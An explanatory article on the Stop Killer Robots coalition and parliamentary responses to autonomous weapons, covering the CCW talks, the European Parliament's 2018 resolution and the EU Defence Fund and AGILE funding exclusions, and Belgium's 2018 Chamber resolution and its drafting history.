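# Stop Killer Robots and parliamentary action in Europe and national legislatures

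## The campaign, the weapons and what a parliament's vote can do

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that find and attack targets without a further human decision. It formed in October 2012, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020), and went public the next year as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its *Annual Report 2025* reports 301 member organisations in 76 countries by the end of that year. Nine organisations steer the coalition, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, and its secretariat is in Geneva. It lobbies diplomats at the United Nations and asks members of parliament to press their own governments. Several parliaments have responded with votes, most prominently the European Parliament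 and Belgium's federal parliament in 2018.

### The weapons and the demand

Suppose a crew launches a drone over a road behind enemy lines. As the drone circles, onboard software compares the camera's pictures with stored images of tanks, and when it finds a match, the drone dives and explodes. The crew chose the road and the time, but no one chose the specific tank. The drone is an autonomous weapon system because, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon system, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

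Selecting a target and attacking it are the weapon's "critical functions". The campaign wants the law to require "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands and directs those two functions enough to be responsible for the weapon's use. A crew arguably has such control if it knows the road is free of civilians, knows what the program tends to mistake for a tank and can call the drone back, but not if it releases the drone over a whole province for a week. Where the line falls between these cases is disputed. UN and EU texts mostly speak of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), but they define the term differently. The states that discuss these weapons in Geneva agreed on a text defining it only in September 2026, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, so parliaments that voted in 2018 had no common definition to use.

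In its early years, the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted the weapons banned before armies fielded them. When France, Germany and dozens of other states endorsed a declaration on the subject in September 2019, the coalition replied with the press release *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019). Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’* (2019) also argued for a pre-emptive ban. The ban would cover "fully autonomous weapons", which Human Rights Watch took to mean weapons that lack meaningful human control. Thirty states had called for such a ban by 2020, although China wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons.

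This left open what the law should say about weapons that combine some autonomy with some human control. The coalition's later demand covers them. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) calls for a treaty that prohibits both systems that would target people and systems that would operate without meaningful human control. Its 2025 mission statement calls for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate". Caribbean governments had set out such a scheme in a September 2023 declaration. It would ban systems that nobody can predict or control and systems designed to use force against people, and regulate the rest. Under that scheme, the tank-hunting drone could be lawful under conditions, but not if it were set to hunt soldiers. When parliaments voted in 2018, they were responding to the older, simpler demand.

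In 2025 the coalition also widened its work to AI systems that propose targets to a human who then decides. These systems fall outside the definition above.

### The treaty talks and why parliaments matter to them

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on these weapons, 4 voted against and 11 abstained. The second received 161 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, and the third received 164 in the full Assembly in December 2025. None of the three opened negotiations. For the second, Human Rights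 Watch (2024) attributed this to a few states, above all the United States. In September 2025 Brazil told the CCW on behalf of 42 states, including Belgium, France, Germany, New Zealand and Norway, that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". On the first day of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the EU. Seven states, including Belgium and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition announced that 98 states wanted binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a report from government experts due in 2028, but did not settle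 whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a release reprinted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, while the coalition called the result a "watered-down mandate".

Parliaments have no seat at these talks, where diplomats negotiate on instructions from their governments, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledges in its guide for campaigners, *Parliamentary engagement*. The coalition argues that members of parliament can still build momentum towards a treaty. The obvious way is to press governments over those instructions, which matter a good deal. During the final days in Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind, according to *Russia and the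 United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from inside a group that advocates a treaty. Governments also set the softer positions. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, and France a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Both governments answer to parliaments that could press them to take a stronger position.

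But a parliament can influence only its own government, and under a consensus rule a single government can block all the others. This is a serious objection to the whole strategy, at least while the talks stay in the CCW. They could move, as willing states wrote the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside it. Human Rights Watch (2021) advised states to choose another forum if that year's review conference gave no mandate to negotiate, and Løvold drew the same conclusion from the 2026 failure. In a forum without a veto, a parliament that won over its hesitant government would add to the support for a treaty, even if other governments still refused.

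A parliament can also pass a national law without waiting for a treaty. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, says both laws helped build momentum for wider bans. In the IPU's *Autonomous weapons*, however, its officials think progress on these weapons is more likely through international agreements with legal force.

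### Five parliamentary acts

A headline that a parliament "calls for a ban" can refer to quite different acts, which vary mainly in whom they oblige to do something.

| Act | What happens | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The parliament adopts a text that states its view or asks others to act | No one in law |
| Motion addressed to the government | Members vote to ask ministers for a particular step | As a rule no one in law; ministers who ignore it face the members who voted for it |
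| Written question or interpellation | One or more members ask ministers to state or defend a policy | Ministers, who owe an answer but can keep it thin |
| Hearing or inquiry | A committee takes evidence and may publish a report | No one as to policy; some parliaments expect ministers to reply to the report |
| Statute | The parliament passes a law | Everyone to whom the law applies, ministers included |

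Parliaments do not always use the terms "motion" and "resolution" in the same way. Belgium's 2018 text is called a resolution but makes requests of the Belgian government, much as a motion would elsewhere. The European Parliament has no national government to instruct, so it addressed its resolution to the EU's institutions and member states. An interpellation is a formal demand that a minister account for a policy. It usually leads to a debate and, in some parliaments, to a vote.

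Only a statute changes what anyone may lawfully do, and a statute can be narrow. For example, EU legislators wrote a spending rule for the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development. The rule governs what EU money may fund but does not restrict how member states spend their own money.

The weaker acts are still useful because they put a government's position on record. UNA-UK, the United Nations association that provides the British campaign's coordinator, published the answers that British ministers gave to written questions in 2022, with the campaign's analysis, in its *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*. The British government insists that it does not plan to develop killer robots, but UNA-UK thinks the defence and foreign policy review of March 2021 raises doubts about the country's direction. Members can compare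 ministers' written answers with the review.

### How the campaign works on members of parliament

Many members of parliament do not see the subject as their responsibility. The IPU observes that they have traditionally left security to the executive and often struggle to fully use their powers over law, budgets and oversight. So a good part of the coalition's parliamentary work is teaching them.

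Stop Killer Robots campaigners address legislators and political parties directly. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who chairs one of the coalition's founding member groups, gave expert evidence to a House of Lords committee and described the campaign's ten years at the United Nations as "very depressing". In Bogotá in 2025, Colombian campaigners and the Organization of American States held a four-hour seminar for members of Congress and their staff, with speakers from the Red Cross and the foreign ministry and participants from several parties. Spanish campaigners gave members of parliament a report with legal and ethical arguments for a ban. Before elections, national campaigns have also surveyed parties on their positions.

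In the summer of 2021, the British campaign set up an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians and staff, with members from the four biggest parties. Members get briefings on British policy, commentary on the international talks and invitations to events, according to Drone Wars UK's *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots*. Joining does not commit anyone to a policy, which presumably makes recruitment easier, but it also makes the group's size a poor measure of support for a treaty.

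The Stop Killer Robots coalition has a toolkit for campaigners elsewhere. Its chapter on parliaments, by Dewaegheneire (2024), the coalition's parliamentary outreach coordinator, reworks material that Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada prepared in 2019 and updated in 2021. He advises campaigners to adapt their approach to the national context and to treat parliamentary outreach as a critical part of their lobbying. The coalition also sends politicians a newsletter and offers constituents a template letter in four languages. It spent only 68,351 Swiss francs on support for national programmes in the last five months of 2025, its first as an independent entity, though member organisations have money of their own.

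Two texts ask members of parliament to commit themselves by name. The older comes from Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of more than 1,300 parliamentarians from 140 countries, which described itself at the launch as the only global parliamentary organisation in the coalition. In an explanatory note of May 2020, the network argued from the history of weapons of mass destruction that a prohibition comes too late once such weapons exist (Parliamentarians for Global Action, 2020). Those who sign its declaration urge states to open negotiations on a prohibition by the end of 2021 and to adopt the treaty by the end of 2022. Both deadlines passed without negotiations. Signatories also undertake to draft and enforce the legislation that would give the treaty effect, and to use their oversight powers to support governments that pursue it.

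The coalition's Parliamentary Pledge, from 2022, is shorter and sets no date. It is open to any sitting member of a national, regional or international parliament. Signatories state that "Machines should not kill people" and promise "to support our governments to negotiate new international law on autonomous weapon systems", which Stop Killer Robots describes as law that rejects the automation of killing and ensures meaningful human control. The pledge drops the word "prohibition", in keeping with the coalition's broader demand, and any promise to legislate. Its wording fits best where a government already wants to negotiate, since members cannot easily support ministers in something the ministers refuse to do.

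The total number of members who have signed is unclear. Digital Watch Observatory's *Stop Killer Robots* mentions signatures from six continents, and the coalition counted 41 new signatures in 2025, from Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Italy, Nigeria, Paraguay and Sierra Leone. None of the 41 came from the United States, Russia, India or Israel. A Geneva group that funds work on the issue named those four countries in Geo News as key opponents of negotiations.

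### Assemblies of many parliaments

Bodies that bring together members of many parliaments have also adopted texts. These bind governments even less than a national resolution does, because no government answers to such a body. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which draws its members from the parliaments of 57 states, called in July 2019 for support for negotiations on a ban. On 27 March 2024 the IPU adopted by consensus the resolution *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (2024), which urges parliaments to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons that operate in breach of international humanitarian law, to regulate the others and to hold their governments to account. The first request asks for little, since using a weapon in breach of that law is already unlawful, but some countries still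 entered reservations. In a stronger statement, which the coalition's timeline dates to 2025, the Central American Parliament urged the region's heads of state and government to back negotiations on a treaty against the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. Seven Central American governments had already called for urgent negotiations on a legal instrument in 2023.

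## The European Parliament's 2018 resolution and the EU funding rule that followed

Members of the European Parliament backed a ban on autonomous weapons in three votes between 2014 and 2018. In February 2014 they adopted a resolution on armed drones by 534 votes to 49. The resolution called for a ban on weapons "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). On 5 July 2018 they adopted recommendations to the Council, where member states' ministers meet, for that year's UN General Assembly, by 390 votes to 103 with 110 abstentions. The recommendations asked the Council to work towards an international ban, as the Campaign's *Parliamentary actions in Europe* reported. On 12 September 2018 members adopted a resolution solely on autonomous weapons, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions.

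The weaker July result probably had little to do with autonomous weapons, since members were voting on recommendations for a whole Assembly session. The September vote is a better measure of opinion because that resolution dealt only with autonomous weapons. Six political groups tabled it jointly, from the left-wing GUE/NGL to the Eurosceptic EFDD.

### What the September resolution asked for

The resolution concerns weapons that lack meaningful human control over the critical functions of "selecting and attacking individual targets". Members asked the Council, the member states and the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy, to adopt a common position on these weapons before the states in the CCW met that November. They also asked them to speak with one voice in such meetings and to work towards starting negotiations on a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

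The common position was meant to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). The Parliament wanted control to continue once the weapon was in use, which was disputed. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Dutch government thought at the time that good programming before deployment gave humans enough control.

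The resolution was not binding. In foreign and security policy, the Parliament can question the High Representative and make recommendations, and the High Representative can propose a common position, but the member states' governments decide. They normally do so unanimously, so any one of the 28 could have blocked a common position.

In the resolution, the Parliament also said it was willing to take a position on the coming European Defence Fund similar to the one it had taken in March 2018 on the rules for an earlier defence industry programme, according to its official summary, *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). This was the part of the resolution that members could act on themselves, because the law needed to create the Fund required their votes.

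### The EPP's motion and the technological edge

A week before the vote, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, had tabled its own text. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) also called for a common position with provisions on meaningful human control, but did not call for a ban or treaty negotiations. Under its definitions, a common position would have had very little to restrict.

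Their motion defines a weapon as autonomous if its designers made it able to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. An army is unlikely to order such a weapon, since commanders want weapons that stick to their task. Software that picks out people and kills them exactly as instructed would not meet the definition. The motion is also lenient about human control, which counts as meaningful if the operator can change the weapon's task or break off an attack to comply with international humanitarian law. An operator who can only stop an attack could therefore pass the test even if the software chose every target.

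The motion also exempted weapons built to defend forces and populations against fast threats such as missiles, though it said that a human should decide on any attack against a crewed aircraft. The EPP warned that if the EU and its members restricted themselves too much while other major powers did not, Europe risked "losing a technological edge" and giving up advantages on future battlefields. It also wanted thorough legal and ethical training for all operators of future autonomous weapons, which suggests that it expected Europe to have such weapons.

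The joint text kept the common position, the reference to meaningful human control and a statement that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapon systems. It dropped the EPP's definition and the warning, and added the call for a treaty. The EPP still co-sponsored it, perhaps because the concession was easy to make in a non-binding text.

In the debate, members still raised the risk to the EU of banning weapons that others kept, and some feared that legislation would hold back civilian research on artificial intelligence, Psaledakis reported for Reuters. The Greens had spent months persuading other groups to hold the debate. Their security spokesperson, Bodil Valero, answered on principle, arguing that no one should hand decisions over life and death to machines. She said that arms manufacturers would always seek profits from future weapons but that autonomous weapons were "a step too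 far", in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018).

That does not address the EPP's worry that Europe would restrict itself while its rivals did not. The Greens' demand for an international ban partly answers this, because a treaty would restrict rivals too, but only those that joined. If Russia stayed out, supporters of a ban would have to argue that Europe loses little by keeping humans in control, and whether that is true depends on how much control the law requires. A stop button is little disadvantage until the enemy jams the radio link to the drone. After that, a weapon that needs a human's approval may be useless, while one that does not can still attack. The EPP's concern was reasonable for such weapons, but its definition would have left almost everything unrestricted.

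### Mogherini's response

Federica Mogherini, then the High Representative, spoke in the Parliament on 11 September, the day before the vote. She told members that the subject might look like science fiction but was not. The EU's diplomatic service summed up her position in four points in EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

- International law applies to all weapon systems.
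- Humans must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- The CCW is the right place to discuss and regulate these weapons.
- Policy should not hamper civilian research.

The service wrote that the resolution reflected this position. It did on human control, but the four points include neither a ban nor a treaty. The service did call for clear rules on which aspects of the technology to prohibit. Mogherini intended to raise the subject with the EU's defence ministers and to keep consulting her Global Tech Panel, which included some of the most vocal experts on autonomous weapons.

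EU governments did not adopt a common position in favour of a treaty. The Parliament had given them about ten weeks to do so, and their views differed widely. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' survey of that month, Austria wanted to negotiate binding law, while Italy thought existing rules could address the concerns and Ireland considered it "premature" to negotiate new ones. France and Germany both proposed a political declaration without legal force, which Germany saw as a first step and France saw as the final outcome.

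The European Parliament recalled its 2018 position in a resolution on artificial intelligence in January 2021. In February 2022, in its annual resolution on defence policy, it insisted on negotiations for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". It also repeated a call, in a resolution on arms exports, to ban exports of products used to develop or make such weapons. Governments changed their positions but did not agree on one, and they were still divided at the Geneva conference of November 2026.

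### How the funding rule took shape

The European Defence Fund has a budget of about 9.5 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. The Parliament and the Council both had to agree to the regulation that created it. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) traces how that regulation came to include a rule on autonomous weapons. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons.

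The European Commission's original proposal, from June 2018, addressed autonomous weapons only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. The Commission wrote that funding for weapons designed to kill without any human control over the decision to attack should depend on developments in international law. No treaty prohibited such weapons, so the recital would have blocked very little funding. The Parliament added an exclusion to the law's operative articles. Its first version covered lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", the wording used in the September resolution.

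Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a partial deal on the European Defence Fund on the night of 19 to 20 February 2019. Much of their discussion of what the Fund should not pay for was about autonomous weapons, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Partial European Parliament/Council political agreement on future European Defence Fund*. The resulting rule, in the second half of Article 10(6) of Regulation 2021/697, bars the Fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that do not offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack when "carrying out strikes against humans". The Fund can still support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

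The final wording is narrower than the Parliament's amendment in three ways:

- **"Possibility".** A weapon now has to allow meaningful control, but no one has to exercise it. A drone with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode arguably qualifies for money.
- **"Against humans".** A weapon that destroys only equipment falls outside the exclusion. A weapon that hunts tanks is harder to place, because destroying a tank usually kills its crew.
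- **Defensive countermeasures.** The Fund can pay for these even if they fire without a human decision.

The regulation defines neither "lethal autonomous weapons" nor "meaningful human control", so the Commission has to interpret them as it judges applications. Under Article 7, companies first assess the ethics of their own project. The Commission then screens the proposal with independent experts before anyone signs a funding agreement, and must reject ethically unacceptable projects. According to Turek, the guidelines include questions about which functions of the weapon will be autonomous and whether these could make it indiscriminate. Turek would like officials from the Fund to explain at international talks how they apply the test. This would be useful because a treaty with the same wording would raise the same difficulty.

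All 27 governments voted for the regulation in 2021, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek calls it the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, and infers that EU lawmakers found existing international law insufficient. Article 10(6) already excludes products that international law prohibits, so the further sentence on autonomous weapons must have been meant to add something. But agreeing not to fund a weapon from a common budget is much easier than agreeing never to build it, and Article 10(6) binds only the Commission and the companies that apply for money.

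In *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry*, the Greens/EFA claimed the exclusion as their success but called the overall deal a "scandal", partly because they thought it let the Fund finance new nuclear weapons. The consolidated version of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 23 December 2025, still contains Article 10(6) as adopted, although legislators had amended other parts of the regulation twice.

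### Three weapons under the three texts

One weapon is a small munition that circles over an area, recognises human shapes and dives at them, with no link to an operator after launch. Another is a drone that waits in the air until an enemy radar switches on, then follows the signal and destroys the radar. A third is a ship's gun that tracks incoming missiles and, once the crew has switched it to automatic, shoots them down faster than a person could react.

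| Weapon | EPP motion | September 2018 resolution | Article 10(6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts people | Not autonomous, because it keeps to its task | Covered | No EU money |
| Drone that homes in on radars | Not autonomous, because it keeps to its task | Probably covered, because no one chooses the individual radar | EU money allowed, because it attacks equipment |
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Not autonomous, and exempt as a defence | Not covered | EU money allowed |

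The gun is an awkward case for the resolution because it selects and attacks individual targets by itself. But European navies already had guns of this kind when the Parliament stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapon systems, so members cannot have meant to include them.

Article 10(6) would no longer bar the munition from the Fund's money if its makers added a link that let an operator approve or refuse each strike, even if soldiers could switch the link off. The munition would still have to pass the ethics check. The words "against humans" narrow the exclusion considerably. The most natural reading is that the Fund may pay for the radar drone, because the drone does not look for people, even though soldiers often sit beside the radar it destroys.

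The EPP's motion was stricter than the law on one point. The EPP wanted a human to make the decision to fire at crewed aircraft. Under Article 10(6), the ship's gun could probably still get funding as a defensive countermeasure even if it could also fire at such aircraft automatically.

### AGILE

In March 2026 the Commission proposed AGILE, a 115-million-euro programme to help small companies bring new defence products to armies within one to three years. Its draft excluded products that international law prohibits but had no separate rule on autonomous weapons. The member states added one in their draft negotiating mandate of 29 May (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*, 2026). Their rule differed from the Defence Fund's. It excluded lethal autonomous systems that "operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control" and those that could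 not be used in compliance with international humanitarian law.

This wording was broader in one respect, because it was not limited to strikes against humans, but its requirement for control was weaker. An officer who orders the launch of the people-hunting munition is part of a responsible chain of command, even though nobody decides whom it kills. The munition might still have failed the second test if it could not tell soldiers from civilians, but a more accurate one could have passed both tests.

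The Defence Fund's formula returned in the compromise that the Parliament and the Council reached in July. The text of 22 July, which the Council of the EU issued under the same title, includes it in Article 9(9) among the operative rules on what the programme may not fund, so it is binding, as in the Defence Fund. The negotiators also repeated it in a recital, adding that the Commission should spare applicants undue paperwork and that checking this requirement "should not cause delays".

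That sentence cannot override the article, but it could influence how carefully officials check eligibility. The award procedure is already quick. The Commission may choose a winner based on the company's declaration that its project is eligible, without supporting documents. It must complete a final evaluation before it pays anything, and must end the agreement if the company turns out not to qualify. The recitals give it four months from the application deadline. The safeguard therefore depends on officials quickly identifying weapons whose makers wrongly declared them eligible.

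The Parliament approved AGILE on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Greens welcomed the programme the same day, saying it would strengthen the EU without funding lethal autonomous weapons. Ministers formally adopted it on 12 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026). AGILE's stated objectives include reinforcing the member states' "technological edge", so the law reflects both the EPP's old concern and the exclusion. This was possible because the exclusion does not restrict most military autonomy.

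The Defence Fund and AGILE both end on 31 December 2027. The exclusion will apply under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 only if legislators write it into the programmes that replace them, and it is unclear whether they will. In their report on AGILE, the Parliament's committees wanted a final evaluation to consider continuing the programme under that budget, according to the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026). An interim report, due by July 2028, would cover matters such as which companies received money and how well the simplified awards worked, but the list of matters did not include how the Commission had applied the exclusion.

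## Belgium's 2018 resolution and the attempts to turn it into law

Two months before the European Parliament's vote, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of the federal parliament, adopted a resolution on killer robots. Twelve members abstained, and a resolution is only a request for the government to act, although people often describe the vote as unanimous and say that it banned the weapons in Belgium. The text was a weaker replacement for one that Green members had introduced nineteen months earlier.

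### The Greens' proposal

On 12 December 2016, Hellings and De Vriendt (2016) tabled *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een verbod op het onderzoek naar, de vervaardiging*, which five other Greens co-signed. It asked the federal government to press for a new protocol to the CCW banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. It also asked the government to introduce a total national ban on the same three activities, so that neither the army nor the services of the justice and interior ministries could have such weapons. This too was a resolution, so even if the Chamber had adopted it, a national ban would still have needed a law.

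The title went further than the requests by including a ban on research and trade. In a recital, the Greens said that a ban need not stop research on robotics, including unarmed military machines such as reconnaissance drones and mine-clearing robots. Even so, critics mainly attacked the reference to "research".

Much of the Greens' case rested on the usual arguments about telling civilians from soldiers and holding someone responsible for mistakes. They also made a less common argument about repression, that a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about mutiny. East German guards did not fire on the crowd when the Berlin Wall fell, and the Greens thought Portugal's dictatorship would not have fallen peacefully in 1974 if its soldiers had been robots. Their concern about repression is why they wanted the ban to cover the police as well as the army.

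### The hearing of December 2017

The defence committee first discussed the proposal in May 2017. Peter Buysrogge of the N-VA, the Flemish nationalist party then in government, credited the Greens with putting the subject on the agenda. But he wanted more precise definitions and suggested a hearing. Eight witnesses spoke at the hearing on 6 December.

According to the committee's record, *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones* (Vandenput and Thiéry, 2018), the defence ministry opposed a ban. Nicolas Lange, from its legal directorate, said that the weapons did not exist and might never exist, that existing international law was sufficient, and that a human could always be held responsible for what a weapon did. The ministry also had a commission that checked new weapons against international law. Lange feared that a ban might harm civilian technology.

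Lange also listed the features that Belgium thought made a weapon fully autonomous. Such a weapon would find its target and decide to use lethal force without any human involvement, could not be switched off or taken over remotely, and could redefine its own mission. Under the French wording of the record, a weapon must have all of these features. This definition is about as narrow as the EPP's in the European Parliament nine months later, and both would exclude a munition that finds and attacks people exactly as instructed.

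The Greens defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. Georges Heeren, who spoke for the technology and defence industry, objected that missiles aboard Belgian warships could already do that, and so in a sense could a police dog trained to attack anyone out of uniform. He argued that nobody could stop the technology, which came from civilian work, and that governments should instead certify weapons before sale.

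Jacques Chabot of the French-speaking socialists (PS) tried to resolve the difficulty over warships with amendments based on the Red Cross's definition, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. He accepted that the definition covered the automatic defences on Belgian frigates, but argued that these could stay under strict rules that took account of the context and the type of target. The Stop Killer Robots coalition later adopted a similar mix of prohibition and regulation.

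Two other witnesses were more sympathetic to restrictions. Denis Jacqmin of GRIP, a Belgian peace research group, suggested that if states chose regulation over a ban, they could confine the weapons to places such as the deep sea and keep them out of cities. He said soldiers rarely used the fully autonomous modes their missiles already had because they preferred to keep control. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, supported the Greens' proposal. He said the call for a ban came mainly from computer scientists and roboticists, who saw no reason to expect that software would be able to tell fighters from civilians where nobody wears a uniform.

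### The vote that did not happen

Supporters expected the committee to vote on 30 May 2018. By then, 88 Belgian experts in robotics and artificial intelligence had called on members to back the proposal. Wouter De Vriendt introduced amendments that answered many of the objections. They limited the ban to weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions, exempted civilian research and research on weapons that a human operator still controlled, and replaced "research" with "development" in the title.

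The governing parties were not satisfied. Tim Vandenput of the Flemish liberals (Open Vld) said that the same screen could go into a computer, a cockpit or a tank, and that a ban on research and development showed contempt for companies. He preferred to wait for an internationally agreed definition. Buysrogge asked whether the Greens now accepted research that could lead to killer robots and opposed only their development. De Vriendt held that research was unacceptable if it led to such a weapon. This principle is clear but hard to apply, since researchers working on image recognition often cannot know how their work will be used. The amendments dealt with most of this problem by exempting civilian work outright, which would have covered Vandenput's screen.

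Several speakers from the governing parties asked for more talks to reach a consensus, and the committee did not vote. Four weeks later, on 27 June, members of all four governing parties submitted their own text.

### Why the governing parties' text went forward

Buysrogge, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones*, explained that they wanted to stop the Belgian army from using the results of research and innovation to kill people in war, without slowing that work itself. They thought a national ban on use could set an example and Belgium did not have to wait for other countries to decide.

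On 4 July the committee voted 9 to 2 to work from this text. Benoit Hellings complained that the majority had produced it only after four meetings on his own proposal, instead of amending that proposal. He also thought the text too narrow, because a Belgian company or university could still develop a killer robot and sell it to someone other than the Belgian army. Alain Top of the Flemish socialists (sp.a) asked why the text did not mention production or possession, as Belgium's landmine ban did. The PS called the text a step backwards.

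Hendrik Bogaert of the Flemish Christian democrats (CD&V) answered that the word "ban" also covered production and military research and development. Richard Miller of the French-speaking liberals (MR) went further, saying that adopting the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium. Nothing in the resolution's requests supports either claim. Bogaert's claim is also odd, since he had just explained that the majority wrote the new text because the committee could not agree on research and development. As Top suggested, members who wanted to ban research and development could have written that into the text.

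The committee adopted the text by 9 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. The Greens' proposal then lapsed, along with all its amendments.

Miller evidently wanted more than he had just voted for, and the next day he and two party colleagues tabled a third resolution, *Voorstel van resolutie over een actieve bijdrage van België* (Miller, Thiéry and Jadin, 2018). They asked the government to ban the direct or indirect financing of the weapons' development, as well as their purchase and use, and to keep working for a CCW protocol that would prohibit them in advance.

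| | Greens' text, with their amendments | Governing parties' text, adopted | MR members' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | CCW protocol against development, production and use | Worldwide ban on use | CCW protocol banning the weapons in advance |
| In Belgium | Ban on development, production and use | Army never deploys them in operations | Ban on financing development, and on purchase and use |
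| Which weapons | Those without meaningful human control over critical functions | "Killer robots", still to be defined | Autonomous lethal weapons, not defined in the requests |

### What the Chamber adopted

The final text, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones* (2018), makes four requests of the federal government:

1. Take part in international working groups, especially under the CCW, to agree on a definition of killer robots and decide which weapons it covers.
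2. Work with like-minded countries for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones.
3. Ensure that the Belgian army never deploys killer robots in military operations.
4. Support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes.

Belgium was already meeting the first request. Miller and colleagues noted that its diplomats had submitted a paper on the definition to the CCW talks by the end of 2017. The second request gave them a goal, but it covered only use and did not mention a treaty or set a deadline, so a government could satisfy it with a few speeches.

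The third request is the strongest because of the word "never", but it covers only military operations by the army, so it leaves out the police. Its larger weakness is that it depends on the first request, since the Chamber itself said that nobody had yet defined the weapons the army was never to deploy. If ministers used the defence ministry's definition, the army would give up almost nothing, whereas under the Red Cross's it might have to switch off the automatic defences on its frigates.

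The resolution's wording on armed drones is muddled. Its title refers to prohibiting the Belgian army from using killer robots "and armed drones", but the request about the army mentions only killer robots. Armed drones appear only in the request about diplomacy, where the Dutch and French texts differ. In the Dutch, "fully automated" comes before "killer robots" and might not apply to the drones, in which case Belgium would be seeking a worldwide ban on all armed drones, including those with a human pilot on the ground. In the French, the equivalent phrase comes at the end and clearly applies to the drones. Buysrogge clarified in committee that the request concerned automated armed drones.

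The resolution did not ask the army to give up drones that a pilot controls. This mattered because, in February 2018, a parliamentary committee on military purchases had approved buying drones that the army could later arm. Hellings asked whether that purchase was linked to the resolution, but the committee's record contains no answer.

### Who voted for it

The full Belgian Chamber of Representatives voted on 19 July 2018. Its *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones* lists 126 members in favour, none against and 12 abstentions, so the vote was without opposition but not unanimous.

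Hellings and De Vriendt, who had started the process, both abstained, as did Top and Chabot. The other eight abstentions came from Filip Dewinter, Barbara Pas and Jan Penris of the far-right Vlaams Belang, Raoul Hedebouw and Marco Van Hees of the radical-left Workers' Party, Aldo Carcaci of the right-wing Parti Populaire, and Hendrik Vuye and Veerle Wouters, who sat as a group of two. The twelve can hardly all have abstained for the same reason. The committee debates suggest that the two Greens and the two socialists found the text too weak.

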